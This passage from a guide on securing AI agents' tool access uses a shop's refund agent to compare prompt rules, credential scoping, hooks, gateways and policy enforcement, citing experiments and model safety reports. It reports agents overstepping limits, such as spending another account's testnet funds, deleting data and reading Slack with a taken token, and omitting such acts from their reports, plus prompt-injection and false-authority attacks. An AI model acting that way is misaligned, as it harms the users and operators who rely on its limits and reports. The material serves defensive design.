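Redirects also defeat a coarse rule. A server can answer a request by sending the client to another address, and many HTTP programs follow automatically. If the tool checks only the first address, whoever controls a permitted site can choose where the request goes next. In the shop, a parcel company's server could redirect a tracking request to the internal order service, and the redirected request might carry the backend credential.

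Many redirects turn the request into a GET, so leaked orders are the more likely result, but some redirects keep the original method and body. The tool should either refuse redirects or treat each one as a new request, checking it against all the rules and choosing the credential again.

### Narrowing the credential

An allowlist is also limited by its author's knowledge of the service. With a narrower credential, the service itself refuses any request the credential doesn't cover, so the shop doesn't have to parse every request correctly.

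Hosting companies have begun to offer such credentials with agents in mind. Qovery (2026) introduced tokens that customers can limit action by action, explaining that roles group permissions together, so a token meant for modifying an environment could often delete it too. PocketOS's token similarly combined permission to do a small job with permission to do a destructive one.

The database company Supabase made limited tokens generally available on October 6, 2026. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) describes tokens that cover chosen projects and give either read or read-write access to each capability, such as storage. Supabase's MCP server now checks these permissions on every tool call. During the earlier trial, the server didn't support limited tokens, so anyone connecting an agent had to use one with full access. Logging in to Supabase's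 command-line program through a browser still creates a token for the whole account, so a developer could issue a limited token for the agent and leave an account-wide one on the same computer.

Services may also accept a credential for uses its issuer didn't intend. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway and obtained a credential from its build servers. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway intended the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. The attacker used that system to read records of other builds, including some secrets that customers had supplied. A permission map with the entry "build credential, for builds only" would have described Railway's intention correctly but omitted this route.

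### OWASP's advice on open-ended tools

OWASP treats the shop's problem as excessive agency, which *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Of the three root causes it gives, the shop's HTTP tool is an example of excessive functionality, and the backend credential is an example of excessive permissions. The $2,400 refund fits the third, excessive autonomy, which means carrying out high-impact actions without independent approval.

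OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions "where possible", such as tools that run a shell command or fetch a URL. An application that has to write a file should have a tool that only writes files, because a shell could also run any other command. If an application doesn't need to fetch URLs, its agent shouldn't have a tool that does.

OWASP applies least privilege to the credential as well as the tool. An agent that recommends products might need only read access to the products table, and the database should enforce that limit. OWASP also advises that actions on a user's behalf run with that user's authority, and that downstream services check every request against policy (complete mediation) instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. It regards logging and rate limits as ways to reduce damage rather than prevent it.

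In one OWASP scenario, an assistant is meant to summarize email, but its tool can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox and forwarding what it finds. OWASP suggests a tool that can only read mail, a read-only credential, and/or a rule that the user must press "send". Any one of these would stop the forwarding.

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. The security testing company Citadelo reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and that the recommended protections changed little. Data from 7,714 incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and expert votes made up most of the rest. The higher rank is evidence that practitioners see the problem more often or take it more seriously, but it doesn't measure how well narrow tools work.

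### The case for general tools

The shop added its HTTP tool because staff couldn't predict every odd job, and writing a separate tool for each would have taken longer than doing the job.

Lane (2026), in *Agents Can Curl, So Why Do I Need an MCP Server?*, argues that an agent can call an API directly with curl, a common command-line program for sending HTTP requests, if the API has a good description, sensible authentication and operations that don't depend on earlier calls. An MCP server in between is one more thing to build, secure and update, and it can stop matching the API.

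*Latchkey* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, adds that models already know how to do this, since their training data includes many examples of curl and agents can look up the current documentation for public APIs. Neither Lane nor Imbue gives measurements, but it is easy to believe that the models of late 2026 can do this.

Imbue accepts that people shouldn't put keys in prompts. Its tool, Latchkey, lets the agent write an ordinary curl request and adds the credential afterwards. This can keep the key out of the model's input, but it doesn't reduce what the key permits. The shop's harness already adds the backend credential this way, and the $2,400 refund still goes through.

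Lane would build the server when a job takes several coordinated steps, when the system has no ordinary HTTP API, or when an agent needs six of two hundred operations. He also thinks control is an underrated reason, because an agent that writes its own requests to a live system will occasionally write one that nobody wanted.

The case for general tools therefore depends mostly on the credential. Let T be the set of requests that the shop is willing to let the agent make. If P, the set of requests that the credential permits, lies within T, then so does E ∩ P, however general the tool is. A coding agent working in a disposable test system, with no access to production keys, can reasonably have a shell. An agent that only reads public web pages needs no credential, and a general tool saves a lot of work there.

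This reasoning holds only if T accounts for everything the tool can reach, including outside servers that would accept customer data without a credential, and P includes every credential the agent can find. PocketOS's arrangement failed to meet the second condition.

The shop doesn't meet the first condition, because the agent reads customers' names and addresses and the HTTP tool can send them anywhere. The backend credential doesn't fit within T either. The shop could look through a month of the HTTP tool's requests to see which odd jobs come up. If nearly all of them are stock and parcel lookups, two small tools could handle those lookups, and staff could do the rest by hand.

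## Why instructions to the model do not enforce access

The shop could leave its HTTP tool and backend credential unchanged and add a rule to the system prompt: "Use the HTTP tool only for stock and parcel lookups. Never use it for refunds." The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the harness puts at the start of the model's input. Adding the rule takes a minute, and it would probably work most of the time, but the permission map would have to list its enforcement as "none".

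### What happens to a rule in the prompt

When a customer asks for a refund, the model receives one long input containing the rule, the conversation and everything the tools have returned, including order notes and tracking pages that outsiders may have written. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over users and users priority over tool results, but that priority is a learned tendency. No separate program checks the model's calls against the rule, so the harness would send a forbidden refund request just as it would a stock lookup.

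The refund tool enforces its cap by comparing amounts in code, so a customer can influence the amount the model proposes but not the comparison. A rule in the prompt has no such separation, because the same model takes both the rule and the customer's words as input.

An access rule written in the model's instructions can fail because of prompt injection, a false claim of authority, or the agent's ordinary pursuit of its task. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the others.

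A prompt injection might be an order note stating that head office has approved a full refund through the backend. Filtering or labelling outside text can help against such injections.

A user can make a false claim of authority in their own message. A customer might write that she is the shop's finance director and that the limit doesn't apply to her. A filter for order notes and web pages would not check her message, and the model can't verify the claim by reading it.

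An agent can bypass a restriction simply by pursuing its task, without any attacker involved. Suppose a customer is owed $140 for a lamp that arrived broken. The refund tool refuses, so the agent uses the HTTP tool instead, because its job is to settle the complaint. PocketOS's agent similarly deleted a volume despite written rules against it.

A case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* had the same cause. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol needed funds to deploy software on Sepolia, a practice network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It had no funded wallet and no permission to use anyone else's. It wrote a script to look for accounts with publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough money, and spent it. Its final report left this out. In its reasoning, the agent justified its actions by noting that Sepolia's currency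 is worthless.

It is also hard to write a rule against an action nobody expects. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. He left his computer and came back to find the agent using its shell to open pages in Firefox and then Safari. He hadn't asked for browser automation and had doubted that the agent could control a window. He had set no rule against this and no harm followed, but a list of forbidden actions in the prompt might well have left it out.

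Even a model that tries to obey may lack the facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a test condition in which the prompt contained an organization's general rules but not the facts about particular people and records needed to apply them. Violations still occurred in 122 of 300 risky cases, down from 286. In the shop, the rule "never refund another customer's order" is little use to a model that sees an order number but not who placed the order.

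### The Uppala experiment

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared forbidding tools through a rule in the prompt with withholding them. The May 2026 experiment used descriptions of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool belonged to a domain, such as payments, analytics or identity, and each agent had authority over one domain.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks meant to draw an agent into a domain where it had no authority, with 50 tasks in each of four categories:

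- **Direct:** the request names the forbidden operation. For example, it asks a customer-records agent to update a client's record and charge the client's card.
- **Indirect:** the request only implies the operation. An analytics agent learns that an audit found users who shouldn't have access, and the request is to revoke "it".
- **Role escalation:** the request claims special authority, such as an administrator's approval to revoke access tokens.
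- **Multi-step:** a harmless step leads to a forbidden one. A developer agent must merge a code change and then validate it by charging a test account.

For each task, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools from the permitted and forbidden domains. In the unfiltered condition, it got no guidance. In the prompted condition, the system prompt listed every authorized tool by name and forbade all others, regardless of how the task was framed. In the governed condition, a proxy server showed the model only the authorized tools and checked each call again when it arrived.

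The score is the share of tasks in which the model selected a tool from the forbidden domain:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the middle column are 30.5–43.9% for Qwen, 1.8–7.7% for Llama and 7.4–16.9% for Haiku, so Qwen's poor result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen had the best score of the three without guidance, so that score did not indicate how badly it would follow the allowlist.

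The models also failed on different tasks. Haiku was most susceptible to claims of authority, selecting a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the allowlist. In one of these tasks, a message to an analytics agent claimed to come from the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund, and Haiku chose Stripe's refund tool. Qwen did worst on indirect requests, where the allowlist didn't help. It selected a forbidden tool in 52% of those tasks without the allowlist and 58% with it. On the multi-step tasks, the allowlist reduced the rate to zero for both Llama and Haiku.

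### How much the percentages prove

Models instructed not to use forbidden tools still chose them in 4.0–37.0% of cases. Uppala's abstract gives this range as 48–68%, but those figures come from the "no guidance" column, which doesn't measure disobedience because those models had no rule to break.

Even that range may be too high for an ordinary agent, since the main runs forced the model to select a tool. An analytics agent given a refund request could obey only by calling an irrelevant analytics tool. A deployed agent can usually reply that it can't help.

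Uppala ran a follow-up in which the models could decline to call a tool, and included 100 requests that no authorized tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call on 99% of these requests, Qwen on 35%, and Llama, which had looked the most obedient of the three, on only 13%. Much of Haiku's 11.5% in the main runs may therefore come from having to choose a tool. The published figures don't show how many of Llama's calls on the other 87% of requests were to forbidden tools.

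Haiku's 99% doesn't measure only obedience either. The follow-up also included 140 legitimate requests, and with the same kind of prompt Haiku handled only 19.3% of them exactly as intended, so it may have avoided tool calls in general. A reply without a tool call can also be a question to the user, and Haiku explicitly refused only 43% of the impossible requests.

Two of the models are small open models from 2024, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, although Uppala calls it a frontier system. Uppala also tested only one wording of the allowlist and says that a better prompt might lower the rates.

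The 0% holds by construction. A model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list, and if it invents the tool's name, the proxy rejects the call. Running 200 tasks confirms little more than that the filter was working. The guarantee carries over to newer models, though the other percentages may not. It depends on correct tool labels and a trustworthy source for the agent's identity.

The guarantee also covers only how tools are labelled, not what they can do. Suppose the shop labels its refund tool "payments" and its HTTP tool "logistics", then withholds every tool labelled "payments". The agent could still send the $2,400 refund through the HTTP tool, and Uppala's measure would record no violation.

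Agents can also send forbidden information through permitted tools. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a synthetic test of agents that were allowed to access some data but had explicit limits on how they could use it. In 40 of 90 restricted sessions across five model configurations, the agents broke the policy through what they wrote in the arguments of permitted tool calls, so hiding forbidden tools wouldn't have prevented any of these violations.

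### Have newer models improved?

Models released in 2026 mostly stay within their limits much better than their predecessors. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, and from two news reports on Anthropic's tests: Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

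| Failure measured | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using credentials or files outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | Help Net Security |
| Looking for a way around a warning or access error | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% | OpenAI |
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a reviewing model had denied | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |
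| Following planted instructions within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Following planted instructions within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% | The Decoder |

These cases are hard by design, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. Most tasks in the sandbox test could be solved only by escaping. The 19% comes mainly from low-stakes situations, in tests without the other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Still, 19% is a high rate for a model that has just received an access error, as the shop's agent does when the refund tool rejects its call.

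The clearest evidence that written rules help comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results OpenAI included in its report. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. This effect is much larger than the one the allowlist had on Qwen.

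Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports separate, less encouraging results from AISI's simulations, in which Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra's reasoning sometimes described an action as out of scope, but Astra took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A newer model can evidently get better at respecting one kind of limit while getting worse at respecting another.

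OpenAI also tested a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

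To test a more typical workload, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user wanted test accounts added to a workspace. The usual interface rejected the request, so Astra tried to create the memberships directly in the database through an administrative connection. In another, Astra took a secret token from a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although Astra had fewer serious flags overall.

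Progress hasn't been steady from one version to the next. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

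None of these tests repeats Uppala's, so there is no figure for current models comparable to Haiku's 11.5%. The best models of late 2026 would probably do far better on such simple tasks, especially if they could decline. But it would be surprising if they never failed, given how often they still fail harder tests.

### Could a reliable model replace outside checks?

Shops already trust people to follow rules that no software enforces. If a model broke the refund rule less often than a human supervisor does, a check in code might seem to add only work and the occasional mistaken refusal. This is a good argument when the operation is low-stakes and reversible. For example, a rule about which of two stock reports to read first doesn't need an enforcement point.

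Refunds are different, partly because an attacker can keep trying. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

**1 − 0.9979ⁿ**

That is about 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI's automated attacks are probably better than those most customers could write, and real attempts aren't independent, which could help an attacker who reuses wording that works. A single success with the backend credential could also cost the shop far more than $100.

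Reliability is also hard to verify. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Any measured rate applies to only one version of a model, so the shop would have to test again at every upgrade, while the check that compares an amount with 100 would stay the same.

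Even a model that always followed instructions would need software to supply some facts. For the rule about other people's orders, the software has to look up who is signed in and who placed the order. The software can then compare the two itself.

OpenAI doesn't yet trust its own models to this extent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can access and do. The paper also warns against relying on sandboxing alone, after an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Outside checks have gaps too, and if everyone has overlooked a route, the model's good behaviour is the only protection there. It therefore makes sense to want a well-behaved model as well as the checks, and to narrow the credential so that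 there is less to protect.

### What instructions are good for

The shop should still write instructions, because they make the agent more useful within its limits. For the support agent, they might be:

```text
For refunds, use the refund tool. It accepts up to $100 per call,
on the signed-in customer's own orders.
If it refuses, do not look for another way to make the refund.
Tell the customer why, and offer to pass the request to staff.
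```

The first two lines steer the agent to the intended tool and away from calls that the tool will reject. In Uppala's follow-up, adding the allowlist to the prompt slightly raised success on legitimate requests for all three models. Llama's rate, for example, rose from 73.6% to 77.9%. These gains are weak evidence because they amount to a handful of the 140 tasks. Withholding the forbidden tools raised Llama's success further, to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's to 48.6%, from 60.7% with the allowlist in the prompt.

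Uppala estimates that putting an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools in the prompt would add about 25,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to every request. If the harness instead shows the agent only the tools it may use, the prompt can be limited to how and when to use them.

The last two lines matter after a refusal. If the refund tool returns only "error", the model has to guess whether the service is down, the order number is wrong or the request is forbidden. Trying another route is sensible in some of these cases. A better message is "Over the $100 limit for chat refunds; staff can approve this." Similarly, when the reviewing model in OpenAI's coding product denies an action, the message also includes an instruction to avoid substantially similar ones. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in that test were retries despite the message, so an access check is still needed even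 when the refusal is well explained.

Strong instructions to stop can make an agent give up too easily. According to ITPro, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent that gives up after any error would send staff every mistyped order number. The shop's prompt should tell the agent to ask for the number again if the tool can't find the order, and to stop only when the tool reports a limit.

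Someone also has to keep the prompt consistent with the code. If the shop raises the cap to $150 in the code but doesn't update the prompt, the agent may turn away customers whose refunds the tool would have allowed. If the shop changes only the prompt, the agent will promise refunds that the tool then rejects.

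## Where a call can be checked

Several components handle a refund call on its way from the model to the order service, and any of them could stop it. Each component has different information and is on different routes to the service, so a rule that works in one may fail in another.

### Following one refund

Suppose a signed-in customer is chatting with the shop's support agent, and the model proposes an $80 refund on order 1042. The amount is under the cap, but the refund could still be a mistake. Someone else may have placed the order, or staff may have refunded it that morning. Or the customer may have only asked when a parcel would arrive, and text planted in an order note led the model to propose a refund. Suppose the shop has also installed a gateway between the harness and the tools to check tool calls.

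Before the model proposes a call, the harness selects which tools to describe to it. A shop's harness can, for example, leave out the refund tool when nobody has signed in. But there is no order number or amount to check yet, so at this stage it can't allow some refunds and block others.

Once the model proposes a call, the harness can check it against the login, the whole conversation and the results of earlier calls. No later component normally has all this information, so the harness is the best place to catch a refund that the customer never asked for. Many agent products let developers add a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) explains that the call waits for the hook's decision, so planted text can't bypass the check just by persuading the model to request a call. In the coding agent Claude Code, a hook can deny a call, but Anthropic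 notes that its approval doesn't override the product's deny rules.

Without such a hook, a framework may not check the arguments at all. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether an argument's value is allowed. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain ran a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The call was fixed in advance to stand in for the output of a manipulated model. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, rejected the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's list.

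An early version of ScopeGate accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount, because a computer evaluates "NaN is greater than 100" as false. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit. The shop could easily repeat this bug, so its cap should also accept only amounts within a range, rather than only rejecting amounts above $100.

The two works differ on LangChain. *Before the Tool Call* lists one of its callbacks as a working enforcement hook, while Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain callbacks can observe calls but can't be relied on to block them. Someone filling in the map should try to block a call with the hook before listing it as an enforcement point.

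The gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's token. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends checking each call here, outside the model and before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. AWS's gateway can catch a refund above the cap, but its ordinary policies can't look up who placed order 1042. AWS's temporal policies could partly make up for this by allowing refunds only on order numbers that an earlier lookup returned. That would work only if the lookup was limited to the customer's own orders.

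The refund tool's code can fetch the order and check whether its customer matches the logged-in user, so it catches a refund on someone else's order. The code has no access to the conversation, and it checks only the calls made through that tool.

Finally, the order service has the current record, including the refund that staff made that morning. Every refund on the shop's four routes reaches this service. But the service doesn't have the conversation, and the credential it receives doesn't identify the customer.

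| Where the check is | User | Task | Arguments | Order record | Returned data | Routes that bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools shown to the model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Every other tool, and hidden tools that the harness would still run |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it looks up the order | Yes | The nightly job, and sub-agents with their own harness |
| Gateway | If the token names the user | Usually not | Yes | Usually not | On some gateways | Requests sent straight to a service |
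| Refund tool's code | If the harness supplies the login | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The HTTP tool, the billing sub-agent and the nightly job |
| Order service | If the credential names the user | If the credential describes the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct changes to the database |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the same trade-off. Moving a check from the model toward the resource makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task and the reason for the operation.

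### Why hiding a tool is not enough

A harness may keep one list of tool descriptions for the model and a separate collection of functions that the harness can run. Removing a refund tool from the list doesn't remove its function. If the model calls the tool anyway, and the harness looks for the tool's name only among its functions, the refund goes through.

Models sometimes request tools they haven't been offered. Czapla (2026), in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, describes an incident at the AI company Answer.AI in which Claude 4.5 called a function it hadn't been given and made up the arguments. The function existed in the user's environment, so the call ran and added a note.

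Czapla then reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which was permitted only one tool, for reading web pages. When a message mentioned another function that existed in the environment but wasn't on the model's list, the model called it successfully. For this demonstration, Czapla had turned off the name check that Answer.AI's library normally performs.

The model usually refused such requests, and adding an exclamation mark to the message was enough to make it refuse, so a few failed attempts wouldn't prove that a harness is safe. The remedy is a line of ordinary code that checks the requested name against the tools allowed in the conversation before running anything. Claude Code combines this check with removing the tool from the model's input, as Uppala's proxy did. According to Anthropic, denying a whole tool removes it from the input and blocks later calls if the model has already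 received the description.

### One planted request, five possible checks

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* follows a denied request through an imagined system. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains planted instructions to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

At the start, the system records that the task allows only reading that week's calendar. The assistant may therefore read the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted. When the assistant tries to look up the salary, the check blocks the lookup because personnel records are outside the task and untrusted text led to the request. The check also blocks the email because the task includes no permission to send anything. Neither block depends on recognizing the planted text as an attack. The user can later review a blocked action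 and approve it once if it was legitimate.

The outcome for the email depends on where the check is:

| Position | What the check can do |
|---|---|
| Next to the model | Block the email by its tool name or recipient, but not connect it with the invitation unless another component supplies that history. A sub-agent that calls the email tool by another path avoids the check |
| In the code around the email tool | Allow only internal recipients, but not distinguish this email from an outside message that the user wanted |
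| At a gateway in front of the email service | Find a valid token and an outside recipient, then either block all outside email or let this one through |
| In the software that coordinates the agents, with a record of where text came from | Refuse the email for the reasons in the trace |
| In the email service | Stop a call that went around the coordinating software |

The email service receives every call, but if the token allows sending email, the service has no more basis than the gateway for refusing this one. If the token allowed only calendar reading, the service could reject the email without any information about the invitation.

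### The placement rule

A check needs the right facts, and it has to be on the right routes. For a given limit, let N be the set of facts needed to apply it and M the set of routes on which it must hold. For a possible enforcement point p, let F(p) be the facts available there and R(p) the routes that pass through it. The point can enforce the limit only if:

**N ⊆ F(p) and M ⊆ R(p)**

A limit that must always hold has to cover every route to the operation, so the check belongs at a point that all the routes cross, usually the service that owns the resource. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* and OWASP advise developers to have the services behind an agent's tools authorize requests themselves.

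If a limit depends on the task, N includes facts from the conversation, so the check belongs in the harness or another component that has those facts. The rules that Li and colleagues derive from a user's request are such limits.

Sometimes no single point both handles every call and has the facts needed to check it. The shop may want to allow refunds only on the order the customer complained about, whichever route the call takes. Every route goes through the order service, but that service has no record of the chat. One solution is to put the missing fact in the credential, for example by issuing a token that allows a refund only on order 1042. Another is to enforce a broad limit in the service and a narrower one in the harness, though the narrower limit won't apply on routes that bypass the harness.

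Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate gives the same protection inside an application, in a separate program beside it or at a central gateway, as long as every consequential call passes through it. This is true of ScopeGate's own rules, which need little more than the call's arguments and settings that the operator fixed in advance. But a rule that depends on the order record or the conversation can be checked only where that information is available.

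There are also practical reasons to check a call early. Changing the order service takes more work than changing a small tool, and a mistake in the service could stop refunds on the website too. If an outside company runs the service, the shop may not be able to add a check to it. The best available place to check calls may then be a gateway that holds the only credential the agent can use.

### Moving the $100 cap

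The shop's cap is currently in the refund tool's code, which is on only one of the four routes. The order service is on all four, but it can't reject every refund above $100, because the website has to refund expensive furniture. The order service needs a way to distinguish the agent's requests from the website's.

The shop should therefore take the backend credential away from the HTTP tool and have the order service enforce the cap on requests made with the refund tool's credential. The service can also add up earlier refunds on the same order, which turns the cap from $100 per call into $100 per order.

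The nightly job needs a separate change because it uses one credential for every line in its file, whether staff or the agent added the line. The tool that adds the agent's lines could mark them, provided the model can't alter the mark, and the job could then submit those lines with the agent's credential. If the shop wants to keep the exception that lets the billing sub-agent refund up to $250 on disputed orders, the order service should check for the dispute as well as the amount.

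| Limit | Facts needed | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed the price paid | The price and earlier refunds | Order service |
| The support agent refunds at most $100 per order | The amount, earlier refunds and whether the agent made the request | Order service, using a credential that identifies the agent |
| The signed-in customer placed the order | The login and the order record | Order service if the token names the customer, otherwise the refund tool's code |
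| The customer asked for a refund on this order | The conversation | Harness |

The refund tool should keep its own check, because it can reject a large refund before contacting the order service and give the model a useful explanation. The permission map should list the order service as the enforcement point for the cap, so that nobody later removes the service's check as a duplicate.

### Out-of-band policy enforcement

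The checks described so far can only allow or refuse a call. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that can also narrow a request and remove data from the reply. They call the design out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE) because the rules are outside the agent's reach. They work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version, but they tested a simplified prototype.

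Suppose an agent asks to list the issues in Jira, the project-tracking service. OBPE handles the call in six steps:

1. A component called a connector translates the call into a typed form that specifies the agent, the action, the resource and the arguments. The platform supplies the agent's identity, so the model can't choose it.
2. The gateway applies the owner's policy, written by whoever is responsible for the data. Every call starts out denied, and only this policy can make it eligible. It therefore sets a ceiling on what any agent can do.
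3. The gateway applies a narrower policy for this particular agent, if there is one. That policy can take away permissions but can't restore anything the owner withheld.
4. The gateway permits, defers or denies the call, and the strictest applicable result wins. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent, and nothing reaches Jira in the meantime.
5. If the call can go ahead, the gateway shapes the request. It might limit the search to one team's issues, lower the maximum number of results or remove fields that the agent may not change.
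6. When Jira replies, the gateway filters out forbidden records, removes or masks fields, and searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords. Only then does the reply go to the agent.

The two policies combine by intersection. Suppose the owner allows a search q with at most n results and the set of fields F₁, while the agent's policy adds the condition t ("only my team's issues"), a maximum of 100 results and the set of fields F₂. The result is:

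**search = q ∧ t, maximum = min(n, 100), fields = F₁ ∩ F₂**

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each part is at least as strict as the owner's policy alone, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for their model, assuming every call passes through the gateway and the connector translates it correctly.

Shaping a reply requires knowing which fields it contains, and most tools don't declare them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers, of which only 234 described their output. For the rest, somebody has to write the description and keep it up to date.

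#### What the trials found

The researchers ran 3,621 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The agents worked on 71 tasks in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a service for managing workplace requests. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A trial counted as "safe and useful" if the agent completed the allowed work without a security failure or any other disclosure of protected facts.

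| Outcome | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

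With the prompt, the answers disclosed much less, but what reached the model hardly changed. A separate reviewing model had a similar problem. It read the agent's messages only after the tools had returned, and 58.6% of those trials, all with Sonnet, still ended in a security failure. None of the comparable trials with OBPE did.

The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% covers only the trials that had rules in the prompt, not all 3,621. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, failures fell by 41.2 percentage points, and safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). A judging model produced both completion measures. With a second judging model, the gain was 19.1 points.

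Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9% largely because some tasks asked for things that the policy didn't allow. The policy denied or deferred the calls in 12 of the 71 tasks, and the agents completed none of those. They fulfilled 90.0% of the five tasks whose calls should pass unchanged and 71.7% of the 54 that needed shaping, which gives:

**(5 × 0.900 + 54 × 0.717 + 12 × 0) / 71 = 0.609**

The tests mostly covered cases where the policy should intervene, and included only five ordinary tasks, too few to estimate how often OBPE would disrupt normal work. The near-zero failure rate is also weak evidence about mistakes in real connectors, since the researchers wrote both the mock services and the rules. The prototype could hold a deferred call but couldn't resume it after approval.

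Across the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, four answers still contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents worked these out from a person's name and the usual format of the organization's addresses. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and reported how many records matched each search, which revealed parts of the addresses. The security metric didn't count this as a failure. A shop that hides a customer's phone number should therefore also stop the agent from searching by it.

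### The time between the check and the refund

A correct check can become outdated before the operation happens. If two $60 refund requests for order 1042 reach the order service at the same moment, each check finds no earlier refunds. Both requests pass, and the customer receives $120 despite the $100 cap. To prevent this, the service must check the total and record the refund in one atomic step, meaning no other refund on the order can come in between.

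Human approval makes the gap longer. AWS recommends pausing high-risk calls, such as payments and outgoing emails, until a person responds, and that could take hours. Meanwhile, staff might refund the order themselves, or the supervisor might withdraw the approval.

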